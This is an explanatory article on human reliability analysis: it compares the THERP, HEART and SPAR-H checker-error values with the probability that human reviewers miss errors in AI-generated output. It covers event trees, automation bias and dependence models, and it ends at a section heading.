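# Human checking of automated and AI output: observed error rates compared with THERP and HEART values

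## What is being compared, and how does human review enter a risk calculation?

In human reliability analysis (HRA), a part of safety engineering, analysts identify the errors people could make in running a system and estimate how probable each one is. HSE's *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a report for the British workplace safety regulator, describes HRA as a body of qualitative and quantitative methods for assessing the human contribution to risk. The field developed around nuclear weapons assembly and then nuclear power stations, where one person often checks another's work. People now check the output of AI systems too, as when a lawyer reads a contract that a language model drafted or a programmer approves generated code.

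Two kinds of figures are meant to estimate the miss probability, which is the probability that a reviewer lets an error through, given that the error is there. Safety analysts take their figures from handbooks, chiefly THERP and HEART. Experimenters give people an automated aid or an AI system that is sometimes wrong, and count the errors they miss. Many other figures quoted for human review measure something other than this probability.

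### Human error probabilities, THERP and HEART

The basic measure in HRA is the human error probability (HEP). The draft edition of the THERP handbook, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), defines it as the number of times people made a particular error divided by the number of chances they had to make it. A technician who takes 2,000 meter readings and gets 6 wrong has an HEP of 0.003. The figure is normally per opportunity, not per hour. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives a range from 1 in 100,000 for very reliable actions to 1 for certain failure, with skilled actions usually between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

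"Error" here means an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, and the term carries no blame. A reviewer who skips a check because he thinks it pointless has made an error, but Swain and Guttmann exclude malevolent behaviour such as sabotage. An error doesn't have to cause harm, so spilling coffee counts even if it lands on the floor and misses the control panel.

HPOG's briefing note *Human reliability analysis* reduces the methods to two principles. Any task has some probability of failure even under the best achievable conditions, and worse conditions raise that probability. The nominal value is the figure an analyst starts with before adjusting for local conditions, and it usually comes with bounds. When Swain and Guttmann write .01 (.002 to .02), they mean that their best estimate is 1 in 100 and they see only about a 10% chance of a value outside the range. If the bounds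 are found by multiplying and dividing the nominal value by the same number, analysts call that number the error factor. For example, a nominal value of 0.01 with an error factor of 5 has bounds of 0.002 and 0.05.

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the oldest of these methods and, by Boring's account, still the most widely used. Alan Swain presented it in 1962 and set out an early form of the calculation in a monograph (Swain, 1963). The final handbook, Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, followed in 1983. According to its abstract, its main purpose is to enable qualified analysts to assess human errors that affect safety equipment in nuclear plants. An analyst using THERP breaks a job into small steps, such as reading a display or restoring a valve, looks up an error probability for each,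 adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results. One of the tables covers checking other people's work, and its best-known entry is about one in ten.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker than THERP and less tied to one industry. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) dates its first proposal to 1985. The analyst matches the whole task to one of nine generic descriptions, each with a nominal value, then selects from 38 error-producing conditions. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, from about 1.2 for ill health to about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task, and the analyst judges how much of it applies. An analyst assessing a reviewer with HEART therefore has to decide which generic description a review most resembles, rather than looking for a checking task in tables as THERP allows.

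Neither THERP nor HEART is as precise as its decimal values might suggest. Swain and Guttmann call most of their THERP values "derived data", meaning extrapolations from related measurements or their own judgement. They concentrated on calibration, maintenance and selected control-room tasks, and had not studied the use of computer systems and video readouts. They also cite the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who compared such a handbook to a surgery manual for a ship's captain, which is good for quite a lot, though some things need a surgeon. They expected naive analysts to misuse their handbook often and to dismiss human errors that mattered.

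### The review step in an event tree

HRA is normally part of a larger calculation, probabilistic risk assessment, which covers equipment as well as people. The analyst draws a sequence of events as a branching tree in which each node has two outcomes, success or failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end. Failure probabilities for equipment such as pumps come from engineering knowledge, while those for people come from HRA.

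A human review of AI output adds one node to the tree, after the node for the output itself. That makes four paths:

- the output is right and the reviewer approves it;
- the output is right and the reviewer rejects it, which costs time;
- the output is wrong and the reviewer catches it;
- the output is wrong and the reviewer misses it, so that somebody acts on it.

The last path is the one that matters for safety, and its probability is

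**P(wrong output acted on) = P(output wrong) × P(reviewer misses it, given that it is wrong)**

If an AI system is wrong in 5 outputs out of 100 and the reviewer misses one error in five, then one output in 100 is wrong and passes review (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01).

This is the standard way to treat what Swain and Guttmann call recovery. In their procedure, the analyst estimates how likely each error is, then how likely it is to go undetected or uncorrected, and then its consequences. Here, the initial error comes from a machine instead of a person. No HRA handbook gives P(output wrong) for an AI system, so it has to be estimated by testing the system on the work in question.

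The formula assumes that reviewers correctly fix every error they notice and that they never change a correct output into a wrong one. If reviewers often introduce errors this way, the calculation needs an additional term, P(output correct) × P(reviewer makes it wrong, given that it was correct).

### Why the miss probability is conditional

The condition "given that it is wrong" follows from the definition of an HEP. A reviewer has an opportunity to miss an error only when there is an error, so the right outputs do not belong in the denominator. An overall accuracy figure puts them there. Take three invented reviewers who each see the same 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong:

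| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 50 | Right outputs rejected, of 950 | Overall accuracy | Miss probability | Wrong outputs acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 1.00 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 19 | 97.1% | 0.20 | 10 |
| C, who is suspicious | 48 | 95 | 90.3% | 0.04 | 2 |

Reviewer A reads nothing and is more "accurate" than reviewer C, who lets through one twenty-fifth as many errors. The reason is visible if one writes accuracy out:

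accuracy = P(output wrong) × (1 − miss probability) + P(output right) × (1 − probability of rejecting a right output)

When 95% of an AI system's outputs are correct, 95% of the weight in the reviewer's overall accuracy comes from how they handle those correct outputs. As the system improves, overall accuracy therefore depends less on the probability that the reviewer misses an error. Converting either figure to the other requires knowing how often the system is wrong and how often the reviewer rejects correct output.

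Other true statements about reviewer B mislead in the same way. Of the outputs B approves, 98.9% are right, and only 1% of all outputs are both wrong and approved, yet B's miss probability is 20%. The 1% is already the product in the event-tree formula (0.05 × 0.20). An analyst who mistook it for the miss probability and multiplied it by 0.05 again would get 1 in 2,000 instead of the correct 1 in 100.

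Measuring the miss probability therefore requires knowing which outputs were wrong. One way is a seeded-error test, in which somebody plants known errors in the material and counts how many the reviewers catch. The planted errors have to resemble those the system makes. Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of blatant errors and 60% of subtle ones (again invented figures). If 90% of the planted errors are blatant, the test gives a miss probability of about 0.11. If 80% of the system's own errors are subtle, the same reviewer's miss probability in use is 0.49.

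This is one form of dependence, which in HRA means the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely. Swain and Guttmann separate the basic HEP, for a task considered on its own, from the conditional HEP, for a task given success or failure on another. Two tasks are independent if the conditional HEP is the same whether the other task succeeds or fails. There is good reason to doubt that AI output and its review are independent, because a question that is hard for the system may also be hard for reviewers, and reviewers often read the system's answer before forming their own.

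Swain and Guttmann write that the most frequent mistake of people new to the work is to ignore such relationships among operators and between operators and equipment. Another mistake they name is assuming that people will always do as they are told. Either mistake makes the estimates too optimistic. An analyst can easily make both when the safety procedure contains the line "a human reviews every output" but does not describe how the review is done.

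### Automation bias, and the two kinds of miss

Psychologists call part of this dependence automation bias, which means using an automated cue in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe a case at the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system that did not use AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Users accepted the system's incorrect figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong.

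Automation bias shows itself in two sorts of error:

- An *omission error* is a failure to notice a problem that the aid did not flag. A driver changes lanes without looking over her shoulder because the blind-spot light stayed dark, and there is a car beside her.
- A *commission error* is following an aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. A driver turns into a one-way street on the instruction of the satnav, past a no-entry sign.

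Omission and commission errors both occur in the review of AI output. Suppose a language model summarises a forty-page contract and leaves out a penalty clause. A reviewer who checks every sentence of the summary but never looks for missing content makes an omission error. If the summary instead gives a notice period of 30 days where the contract has 90, a reviewer who approves it with the contract open in the next window makes a commission error. In the event tree, both are the same event, approval of a wrong output, so both belong in the miss probability. A test that plants only false statements covers only commission errors, and its result may not hold for missing clauses.

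The miss probability also includes misses not caused by automation bias. A reviewer who is tired or does not know the subject can miss an error without relying on the machine. If the reviewer had no contradicting information within reach, approving a wrong output is not strictly a commission error, but it still counts as a miss in the formula because somebody acts on that output.

The HRA handbooks use "omission" and "commission" differently from the automation-bias literature. Swain and Guttmann define an omission as a step that a person fails to perform and a commission as a step performed incorrectly. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports Swain's distinction in much the same terms. A reviewer who signs without reading has committed an omission in THERP's sense, whether the AI system left something out or got something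 wrong. Below, both words have their automation-bias meanings unless THERP is named.

### What "overstating the value of review" could mean

A claim about human review can be too generous in two senses, and they do not always agree.

A claim about human review can overstate the share of errors caught or understate the residual risk. The share caught is 1 minus the miss probability, and it is the natural measure of whether reviewers do their job. The residual risk is the probability that a wrong output still goes through after review. A safety case needs this second measure because the people who sign it off are accepting the risk that remains.

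Suppose one analyst assumes that reviewers miss 1 error in 100 when they actually miss 10. The share caught is 90% instead of 99%, a difference of 9 percentage points, but the residual risk is ten times what the analyst claimed. A second analyst assumes 10 misses in 100 when the actual number is 30. The share caught is 20 percentage points lower than assumed, but the residual risk is only three times the claim. The second analyst's error is therefore larger than the first's when measured by the share caught, but smaller when measured by the ratio of actual to claimed residual risk.

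A miss probability cannot exceed 1, so an analyst who assumes that a reviewer misses 1 error in 10 can understate the residual risk by a factor of at most 10, and one who assumes 1 in 1,000 by a factor of at most 1,000. This limit applies only to the miss probability of a single review. The analyst can also understate residual risk by underestimating how often the AI system is wrong, or by multiplying the miss probabilities of two reviewers as if they were independent.

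How serious an overstatement is then depends on the target. Suppose an organisation will tolerate one wrong output in 1,000 and its AI system is wrong once in 100. Its reviewers must miss no more than one error in ten. If they miss three in ten, the rate of wrong outputs will be three times the target. If the system were wrong only once in 10,000, the organisation would meet its target even if the reviewers approved everything unread.

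## What probability of failure does THERP give a human checker?

THERP estimates that a person who checks someone else's routine work against a written list has a 0.10 probability of missing an error. The value comes from Swain and Guttmann's table of checking failures, usually cited as Table 20-22 of the 1983 edition. The figures below come from the 1980 draft, which may differ in detail, so a safety case should use the values in the 1983 edition.

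### The values for each kind of check

| Kind of check | Miss probability | Bounds | Value ÷ lower bound | Upper bound ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, with a checklist or written procedure (includes looking over someone's shoulder) | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Routine, without written materials | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Special, short-term, one of a kind | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 5 | 2 |
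| Hands-on, with special measurements | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.5 | 2 | 50 |
| Second checker of a routine task | 0.5 | none given | – | – |
| Reader/checker in a two-person team | 0.5 | none given | – | – |

The upper bound of 0.5 for hands-on checking should probably be 0.05, since no other upper bound in the table is more than five times the corresponding failure probability.

The value of 0.05 applies to a break in routine, as when an operator asks a colleague to look at one thing, or when a supervisor takes extra care in checking a novice. Hands-on checking has a value of 0.01 because the checker does something active, such as taking a measurement, and Swain and Guttmann expect the checker to perform nearly as well as the person who did the job. A reader/checker reads instructions aloud to a colleague and checks the colleague's work as it is done. A second checker looks at work that somebody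 has already passed. Swain and Guttmann give no credit for a third checker, and little or none for people who check their own work.

For AI output, the 0.10 value most closely fits a lawyer who checks an AI-written summary against the contract, using a list of points to verify. Without the list, 0.20 fits better. A programmer who runs his own tests on generated code is closer to hands-on checking, but only for faults that the tests can reveal.

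The draft bounds don't correspond to a single error factor. An error factor of 5 would give the failure probability of 0.10 an upper bound of 0.5 (0.10 × 5), the same as in the draft, but a lower bound of 0.02 (0.10 ÷ 5), which is lower than the draft's. The same error factor would give 0.20 an upper bound of 1.0 and 0.5 an upper bound of 2.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so the analyst has to cap the 2.5 at 1.

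Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a companion to the final edition of the handbook, describe such bounds as roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles of the values expected for an action across all scenarios. The bounds rest on subjective judgement, and Bell and Swain warn against reading them as statistical confidence limits. With an upper bound of 0.5, the range includes a plant where checkers miss 40% of errors, four times the nominal 0.10, and an analyst who uses the 0.10 without the bounds leaves out that possibility.

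### Where the values came from

Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They extrapolated from studies of industrial inspectors, published between 1958 and 1975, and from their own experience of weapons production. The inspectors in those studies found between 30% and 90% of the defects, so their miss probabilities ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. THERP's value for routine checking with a list is therefore at the low end of that range.

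Swain and Guttmann chose that end because they judged that checking in a nuclear plant is generally less passive than inspection on an assembly line, and that the checker usually knows what a fault would look like. Inspectors did worst when 1% or fewer of the items were defective, when they only looked, and when each item could have several kinds of defect. They did best when defects were more common, when they took an active part in production, and when they were looking for one or a few well-defined faults.

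WASH-1400, an earlier US study of reactor accident risk, also used 0.10, and the THERP handbook reports no data since then that justify changing it. The handbook halves this value to 0.05 for one-off checks, on the ground that the checker is more alert, and doubles it to 0.20 for checks without written materials. Three rows of the table therefore depend on one judgement, and if 0.10 is wrong for some kind of work, 0.05 and 0.20 are probably wrong too.

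Much review of AI output has the features that Swain and Guttmann associated with poor inspection. A good system makes few errors, the reviewer mostly just reads, and a single document can contain different kinds of error, such as an invented fact, a wrong number and a missing clause. This is a reason to expect a probability of failure above 0.10.

A more basic restriction is that Swain and Guttmann assume, for every row, that the checker can observe directly what is being checked and has nothing to interpret. This is true of checking whether a valve is open or whether a summary gives the same notice period as the contract, but not of judging whether a diagnosis is sound or a legal argument holds. Bell and Swain likewise write that most of the handbook's values concern rule-based actions and that there is relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision-making. The 1983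 edition added models for estimating the probability of a correct diagnosis, but these are for operators responding to plant events.

Bell and Swain also list conditions that hold unless the handbook states otherwise:

- the plant is operating normally and the operators are under an optimal level of stress;
- the staff wear no protective clothing;
- administrative control, meaning how far managers see that people follow the rules, is about average for the industry;
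- the staff are qualified and have held their present positions for at least six months;
- lighting, noise and physical comfort in the control room are adequate.

An office can satisfy most of these conditions more easily than a power station can, but probably not the one on experience. A new reviewer of AI output may know the subject well but have no practice in checking that system's work, so the analyst has to decide what the six months of experience should refer to.

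Most of the handbook's values are extrapolations, so Bell and Swain tell analysts to use better data on human performance if they can find it. An analyst who replaces the 0.10 with a value measured for their own reviewers is therefore using the method as intended.

### Checks that people skip or only appear to make

The values in the checker table apply to checks that people carry out. Swain and Guttmann give separate estimates for failures to do what the plant requires:

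| Failure | Probability | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to start a checking function | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
| Failing to carry out a plant policy when nobody checks | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| Failing to use written calibration procedures | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Failing to use written maintenance procedures that are available | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.9 |
| Failing to use a checklist properly | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

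Proper use of a checklist means doing one step and ticking it off before starting the next. Swain and Guttmann had watched people complete several steps and then tick them all at once. According to a footnote, some reviewers of the draft thought even the 0.5 probability was too optimistic.

The analyst has to combine the probability *s* that someone skips the check with the probability *m* that a completed check misses the error. The overall probability that an error gets through is *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*. With *m* at 0.10, skipping one check in a hundred raises the total only to 0.109, but skipping three in ten raises it to 0.37. Misusing the checklist has a smaller effect. If half the checkers misuse it, and those who do are no better than people without a list, the average miss probability is 0.15.

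Some checks are required by a written procedure but not carried out as written. At an assembly plant that strongly emphasized quality, the procedure told the assembler to call an inspector whenever he tightened certain fasteners. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in his own procedures, then watch the meter on the wrench. If he had done so, Swain and Guttmann would have given the check its usual 90% credit. Instead, the assembler called over his friend Joe, who asked him what the torque was supposed to be. The assembler told him, then tightened the fastener with Joe looking over his shoulder, but he watched Joe instead of the meter. After a while Joe said it was fine. An analyst who credited this inspection with catching 90% of errors would have understated its probability of failure by a factor of ten.

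Joe's question undermined the check before the tightening began, because it led him to use the assembler's source for the right value instead of his own. A reviewer undermines her check in the same way if she asks an AI system whether its answer is correct, or judges a summary against the explanation that came with it.

Swain and Guttmann reject the common objection to checking that people work less carefully if they know someone will check their work. For this to cancel the benefit, the first person's error probability would have to rise by a factor of 1 ÷ *m*, where *m* is the probability that the checker misses an error. If the checker misses one error in ten, that is a tenfold rise, and Swain and Guttmann knew of no such case in the work they covered. The argument is weaker for a poor check, since at a miss probability of 0.5 the first person's error probability only has to double.

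Later experience in industry strengthens the objection. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, describe a safety review for a British nuclear operator in which a large proportion of human failures involved checking activities. Staff relied on two-person checks because they believed someone else would spot any errors, and the checks became habitual, with little real appraisal. Watson and Sides also mention cases where one person working alone did better than two. They give no miss probabilities, so their findings don't provide an alternative to the 0.10.

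### Faults that no alarm announces

The checker table covers a person who has something specific to verify. When an AI system makes an omission error, such as leaving out a clause or failing to flag an abnormal scan, the output may give the reviewer no sign of where to look. The closest control-room equivalent is a display that drifts outside its normal range without setting off an alarm.

Swain and Guttmann call this an unannunciated deviant display and treat it separately from checking other people's work. They give one set of estimates for the first inspection of the panels, with no special cue to alert the operator, and another for each hourly scan after that. They distinguish meters with limit marks, which show the acceptable range on the dial, from other displays. For a person who walks round the plant looking for anything out of order, they estimate that the probability of noticing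 a fault falls on successive days. An operator who has missed a fault once is therefore less likely to notice it next time, so multiplying the same miss probability by itself for every round would be a mistake.

A later method gives figures for the difference that an alarm makes. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body of the US power industry, published the Cause-Based Decision Tree method in 1992 and adapted some of its probabilities from THERP. Idaho National Laboratory reproduces the decision trees in a course book on HRA. One of them estimates the probability that operators fail to attend to information they need. For operators who have to monitor an indicator until it reaches some value, the tree gives:

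| Workload and position of the indicator | With an alarm | Without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Low workload, front panel | 0.00015 | 0.003 |
| Low workload, back panel | 0.0003 | 0.006 |
| High workload, front panel | 0.00075 | 0.015 |
| High workload, back panel | 0.0015 | 0.03 |

In every row, the missing alarm makes failure 20 times as likely. High workload multiplies the probability by 5, and a position that takes the operator away from the main control area doubles it.

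Even the highest of these values, 0.03, is lower than the 0.10 for a routine check, but this does not mean that unannounced faults are easier to catch than announced ones. The operators in the decision tree know which indicator matters and roughly what it will show, and the probabilities are for failing to look at it often enough. A reviewer who does not know that a penalty clause is missing has no indicator to watch. The factor of 20 is more useful here than the values themselves, as specialists' estimate of how much people depend on being told about a fault.

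If an AI system produces text and also flags problems, its flags act as alarms. The reviewer may then be far more likely to miss unflagged errors than flagged ones, and averaging the two miss probabilities hides this difference.

### The dependence model

The checker's two values of 0.5 come from THERP's treatment of dependence. Swain and Guttmann divide the range into five levels, from zero to complete. Let N be the probability that a person fails at a task when nothing connects it with the task before. If the earlier task has failed, the probability that this one fails too is:

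- zero dependence: N
- low dependence: (1 + 19N) ÷ 20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6N) ÷ 7
- high dependence: (1 + N) ÷ 2
- complete dependence: 1

In the event tree for reviewing AI output, the earlier failure is the AI's wrong output, so the equation gives the probability that the checker misses the error.

The equation for low dependence can be written as 1/20 + (19/20)N. This can be read as meaning that in 1 case out of 20 the second person is certain to fail along with the first, and in the other 19 they fail with their usual probability, N. The share of cases in which they are certain to fail is 1 in 7 for moderate dependence and 1 in 2 for high dependence.

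| N | Low | Moderate | High | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 1 |

However good the checker is, the miss probability therefore cannot fall below 0.05 at low dependence, about 0.14 at moderate and 0.5 at high. Cutting a reviewer's N from 0.10 to 0.01 lowers the miss probability by only about a third at moderate dependence and by less than a tenth at high dependence. An organisation whose reviewers depend heavily on the AI system's answer will gain much more from changing how its reviewers work than from hiring better ones.

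For second checkers, Swain and Guttmann round the result for high dependence to 0.5. They cite one experiment on repeated checking, in which experienced inspectors at an electronics plant examined the same products several times. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and the next two each found about 15% more. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing.

These figures allow a rough test of the equations. The first inspection missed 55 defects in 100. If the second had been independent, it would have found about 25 of those 55. It found about 15, which is a miss probability of 0.73. With N at 0.55, the equations give 0.61 for moderate dependence and 0.78 for high, so the result falls between the two, nearer to high. Part of the effect may arise because the defects that survive a first inspection are likely to be harder to find, rather than because one inspection influenced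 the other. Swain and Guttmann thought the setting had, if anything, overstated the benefit of repeated checking, because the inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, while a second checker in a plant may regard the job as make-work.

The table's 0.10 may already include some dependence, so it may not be the right value of N for the moderate-dependence equation, where it gives 0.23. The inspection studies behind the 0.10 counted misses among defects that were present. Swain and Guttmann also write in their discussion of the table that checkers who believe an operator is reliable expect to find nothing wrong, and often fail to see even a clearly visible error. Adding dependence for that same expectation would count its effect twice.

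The argument for adding the adjustment is that the 0.10 value applies to a routine checker who has a written list or procedure, and so a standard of what is right that is separate from the work. A reviewer who takes her standard from the work under review has no such separate standard. On balance, an adjustment seems justified when the reviewer relies on the AI system for facts she is meant to verify, but not merely because she knows the system is usually right.

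### A reviewer who sees the AI system's answer first

Watson and Sides, who give the clearest practical account of independence, say that the check should be separate from the original work in time and distance, and that the checker should use different sources of information. If the first person passes on a wrong result before the check, the checker expects that result and misses the error. They quote a health care definition of double-checking that requires the first practitioner not to tell the second what to expect to see.

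Most review of AI output fails the last condition by design, because the reviewer starts with the system's answer. That rules out zero dependence in an ordinary review and makes low dependence hard to defend. A lower level of dependence could be justified if the reviewer worked out her own answer before seeing the system's, but she would then save little time.

The choice between moderate and high dependence is less clear, and specialists differ even when both parties are people. Swain and Guttmann assign high dependence to the reader/checker in a two-person team, whose task they consider passive. In an exercise for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, Kelly and Boring (2009) assign moderate dependence between a control room supervisor who reads out an emergency procedure and the reactor operator who carries it out. The two arrangements are similar but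 not identical. With N at 0.10, moderate dependence gives a failure probability of 0.23, and high dependence gives 0.55.

It seems reasonable to set the level of dependence by what the reviewer does after seeing the answer. If she finds the notice period in the contract and compares it with the summary, moderate dependence seems right, because she has been told what to expect but has her own evidence. If she only reads the summary and judges whether it sounds plausible, her position is like the passive reader/checker's, and high dependence fits. If she accepts the system's own account of why it is right, she is in Joe's position and the dependence is complete. The equations convert a judgement about working arrangements, not a measurement, into a number, and two competent analysts can disagree by more than a factor of two.

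### Human and machine errors

Every value in the checker table and the guidance for choosing a level of dependence concern errors made by people. Choosing a level does not establish whether the values or the guidance apply to a machine's errors.

The equations take only a probability and a level of dependence, so they give the same answer whether a person or a machine did the earlier task. The mechanism that Swain and Guttmann describe also applies to machines, since a checker can come to believe that a machine is reliable and stop expecting errors from it. Conversely, they say that a checker who knows the operator is a novice takes extra care, and they give this checker a failure probability of 0.05 instead of 0.10. Reviewers who distrust a new AI system may take similar care until it has been right for some months.

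The guidance for choosing a level transfers less well. SPAR-H, a simpler HRA method for nuclear plants, uses the same five equations, and its worksheet in the Idaho National Laboratory course book gives explicit rules. The analyst records whether the two actions involve the same crew, whether they are close in time, whether they take place in the same location, and whether additional cues are available for the later one. Some of the combinations are:

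| Crew | Time | Location | Additional cues | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Close | Same | Yes or no | Complete |
| Same | Close | Different | Yes or no | High |
| Same | Not close | Different | No | Moderate |
| Same | Not close | Different | Yes | Low |
| Different | Close | Same or different | Yes or no | Moderate |
| Different | Not close | Same or different | Yes or no | Low |

A reviewer who reads an answer on screen as soon as the system produces it is close in time and in the same location. If the analyst counts the reviewer and the AI system as different crews, the dependence is moderate and the miss probability is 0.23 for N = 0.10. If the analyst counts them as one crew, the miss probability is 1. The worksheet gives no basis for choosing between the two, because a crew means people who share training, habits and a conversation. It also gives a close-in-time reviewer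 no credit for additional cues, although Watson and Sides would have the reviewer use an independent source of information.

HRA does have a treatment of people whom a machine misinforms. Another of the EPRI decision trees covers instrument readings that do not match what the procedure leads operators to expect. The probability that they are misled depends on their preparation:

- 0.003 if the procedure warns that the reading may differ;
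- 0.01 if there is no warning but they have practised the same situation in a simulator;
- 0.1 if they have had only general training that should let them recognise a wrong reading;
- 1 if they have had none of these.

An operator misled by a faulty gauge is a closer analogy to a commission error than one person checking another's work. A reviewer who knows in general that language models invent facts resembles the operators with general training, and the value is again 0.1. A reviewer who has no idea that the system can be wrong in this way would get no credit. The figures are still judgements about trained control room staff who follow a written procedure, and they don't account for how convincing the false information is, although a language model, unlike a gauge, can give reasons for a false number.

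An analyst can therefore apply the dependence equations to AI output to state an assumption and work out its consequences. The resulting values are not evidence about reviewers of AI output, and the handbook does not support presenting 0.23 as "the THERP value" for such a reviewer.

### Second checkers in SPAR-H

An organisation that finds one reviewer inadequate may add another. THERP and SPAR-H both forbid multiplying ordinary checkers' miss rates as if the checkers were independent. Under that calculation, if each reviewer missed one error in ten, two together would miss 1 in 100 and three would miss 1 in 1,000. The two methods replace it with different rules.

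SPAR-H has no separate table for checking. The analyst starts from 0.01 for a task that involves diagnosis or 0.001 for a simple action, multiplies by factors for conditions such as time and stress, and then applies the dependence equations. A review that calls for thought would start from 0.01, a tenth of THERP's value for a routine check. If there is barely enough time, a multiplier of 10 raises this to 0.1. Even without that adjustment, dependence removes most of the difference between SPAR-H's 0.01 and THERP's 0.10. The two values become 0.15 and 0.23 at moderate dependence, and 0.51 and 0.55 at high dependence.

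For a series of checkers, the SPAR-H worksheet sets minimum levels. If a failure is the third error in the sequence, the dependence is at least moderate, and if it is the fourth, at least high. Counting the original mistake as the first error, the first checker's miss is the second error and the second checker's miss is the third. The table shows the probability that every checker misses the error, taking N as 0.10 for each and giving the first checker no dependence on the original work:

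| Checkers | Independent | THERP (1980 draft) | SPAR-H minimum levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
| Three | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.013 |

With THERP, a second checker halves the residual risk and a third does not reduce it further. With the minimum level of dependence in SPAR-H, a second checker cuts the risk to less than a quarter and a third reduces it again. These SPAR-H figures are the most favourable the worksheet allows, because its rules on crew, time, location and cues can require a higher level of dependence. Two checkers from the same crew who work close together in time and place are completely dependent, so the second does not reduce the risk.

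EPRI's decision-tree method is stricter about how many opportunities for recovery an analyst can credit. According to Idaho National Laboratory, its general rule is to credit only the most certain one, especially when operators have less than an hour. Crediting more than one may be justifiable when they have several hours. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has acknowledged that HRA methods rest on different assumptions and approximations and often produce different results.

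All these rules concern people who check the same work one after another. For AI output, they suggest that the assumed level of dependence should reflect what the second reviewer sees. If she sees both the AI system's answer and the first reviewer's approval, she has two reasons to expect no error, and THERP's 0.5 is easier to defend than SPAR-H's minimum. If she receives only the question and the source documents, she is redoing the work, and the analyst can argue for a lower level of dependence.

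## What does HEART give for the same task?

HEART has no value for a checker to set beside THERP's 0.10, only values for nine generic types of task. Sandom and Harvey (2004), in *Human Factors for Engineers*, list eight of the nine types, with bounds at the 5th and 95th percentiles:

| Type | Task | Nominal value | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.97 |
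| B | Moving a system to a new or original state in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| C | Complex, needing a high degree of comprehension and skill | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| D | Fairly simple, done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| E | Routine, highly practised and rapid, needing relatively little skill | 0.02 | 0.007 to 0.045 |
| F | Moving a system to a new or original state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008 to 0.007 |
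| G | Completely familiar, done several times an hour by a highly trained and motivated person who has time to correct errors | 0.0004 | 0.00008 to 0.009 |
| H | Responding correctly to a system command, with an automated supervisory system that interprets the situation accurately | 0.00002 | 0.000006 to 0.0009 |

The ninth type is for miscellaneous tasks that fit none of these descriptions, and its nominal value is 0.03.

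None of HEART's task types is a pure checking task. Only type F mentions checking, and only as part of another job, such as isolating a pump. Its value of 0.003 is the probability that the job goes wrong despite the checking, whereas an analyst assessing a review needs the probability that the check itself fails.

HSE gives the bounds for type F as 0.00008 to 0.009. These are the bounds for type G in the table above, so this is probably a copying error. An analyst who uses the bounds in a safety case should confirm them in the original papers by J. C. Williams, who devised HEART.

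### Which type fits a review?

The HEART value depends on what the reviewer does. If she compares the notice period in an AI-written summary with the one in the contract, many times a day, type E fits fairly well and gives 0.02. If she skims whole summaries between other jobs, type D fits better and gives 0.09. If she has to judge whether a legal argument holds, the task is complex and type C gives 0.16.

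Type D's value is almost the same as THERP's 0.10, but the two values describe different situations. THERP's checker has a written list and is checking normally, while the person in type D is hurrying or paying little attention. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that either value is correct.

Type G, whose value is 225 times lower than type D's, may not fit this task even if an analyst believes the reviewers are careful. Its description seems to suit a well-trained professional who reviews several outputs an hour, but the miss probability concerns only the wrong outputs, which may be rare. A reviewer who sees ten outputs an hour from a system that is wrong once in 100 meets, on average, one error in ten hours of work, so she does not find errors several times an hour, even if approving correct output is completely familiar to her.

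Sandom and Harvey report that assessors often struggle to assign a task to a type, partly because the descriptions already contain some of the conditions that HEART adjusts for separately. For example, they ask how to classify a task that is done at speed, like type A, but has well-known consequences. HSE makes a similar criticism and warns that two assessors can reach very different probabilities for the same task. HEART has done about as well as THERP in validation studies, but that does not establish which type a review belongs to.

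Sandom and Harvey consider HEART useful for quick estimates on simple tasks, but not for violations, where people knowingly break a rule, or mistakes, where they carry out a wrong intention. A reviewer who approves a false but plausible claim because they judge it to be true has made a mistake in this sense. HEART is better suited to slips, such as when a reviewer means to compare two numbers but overlooks the difference.

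### Type H assumes that the automated system is right

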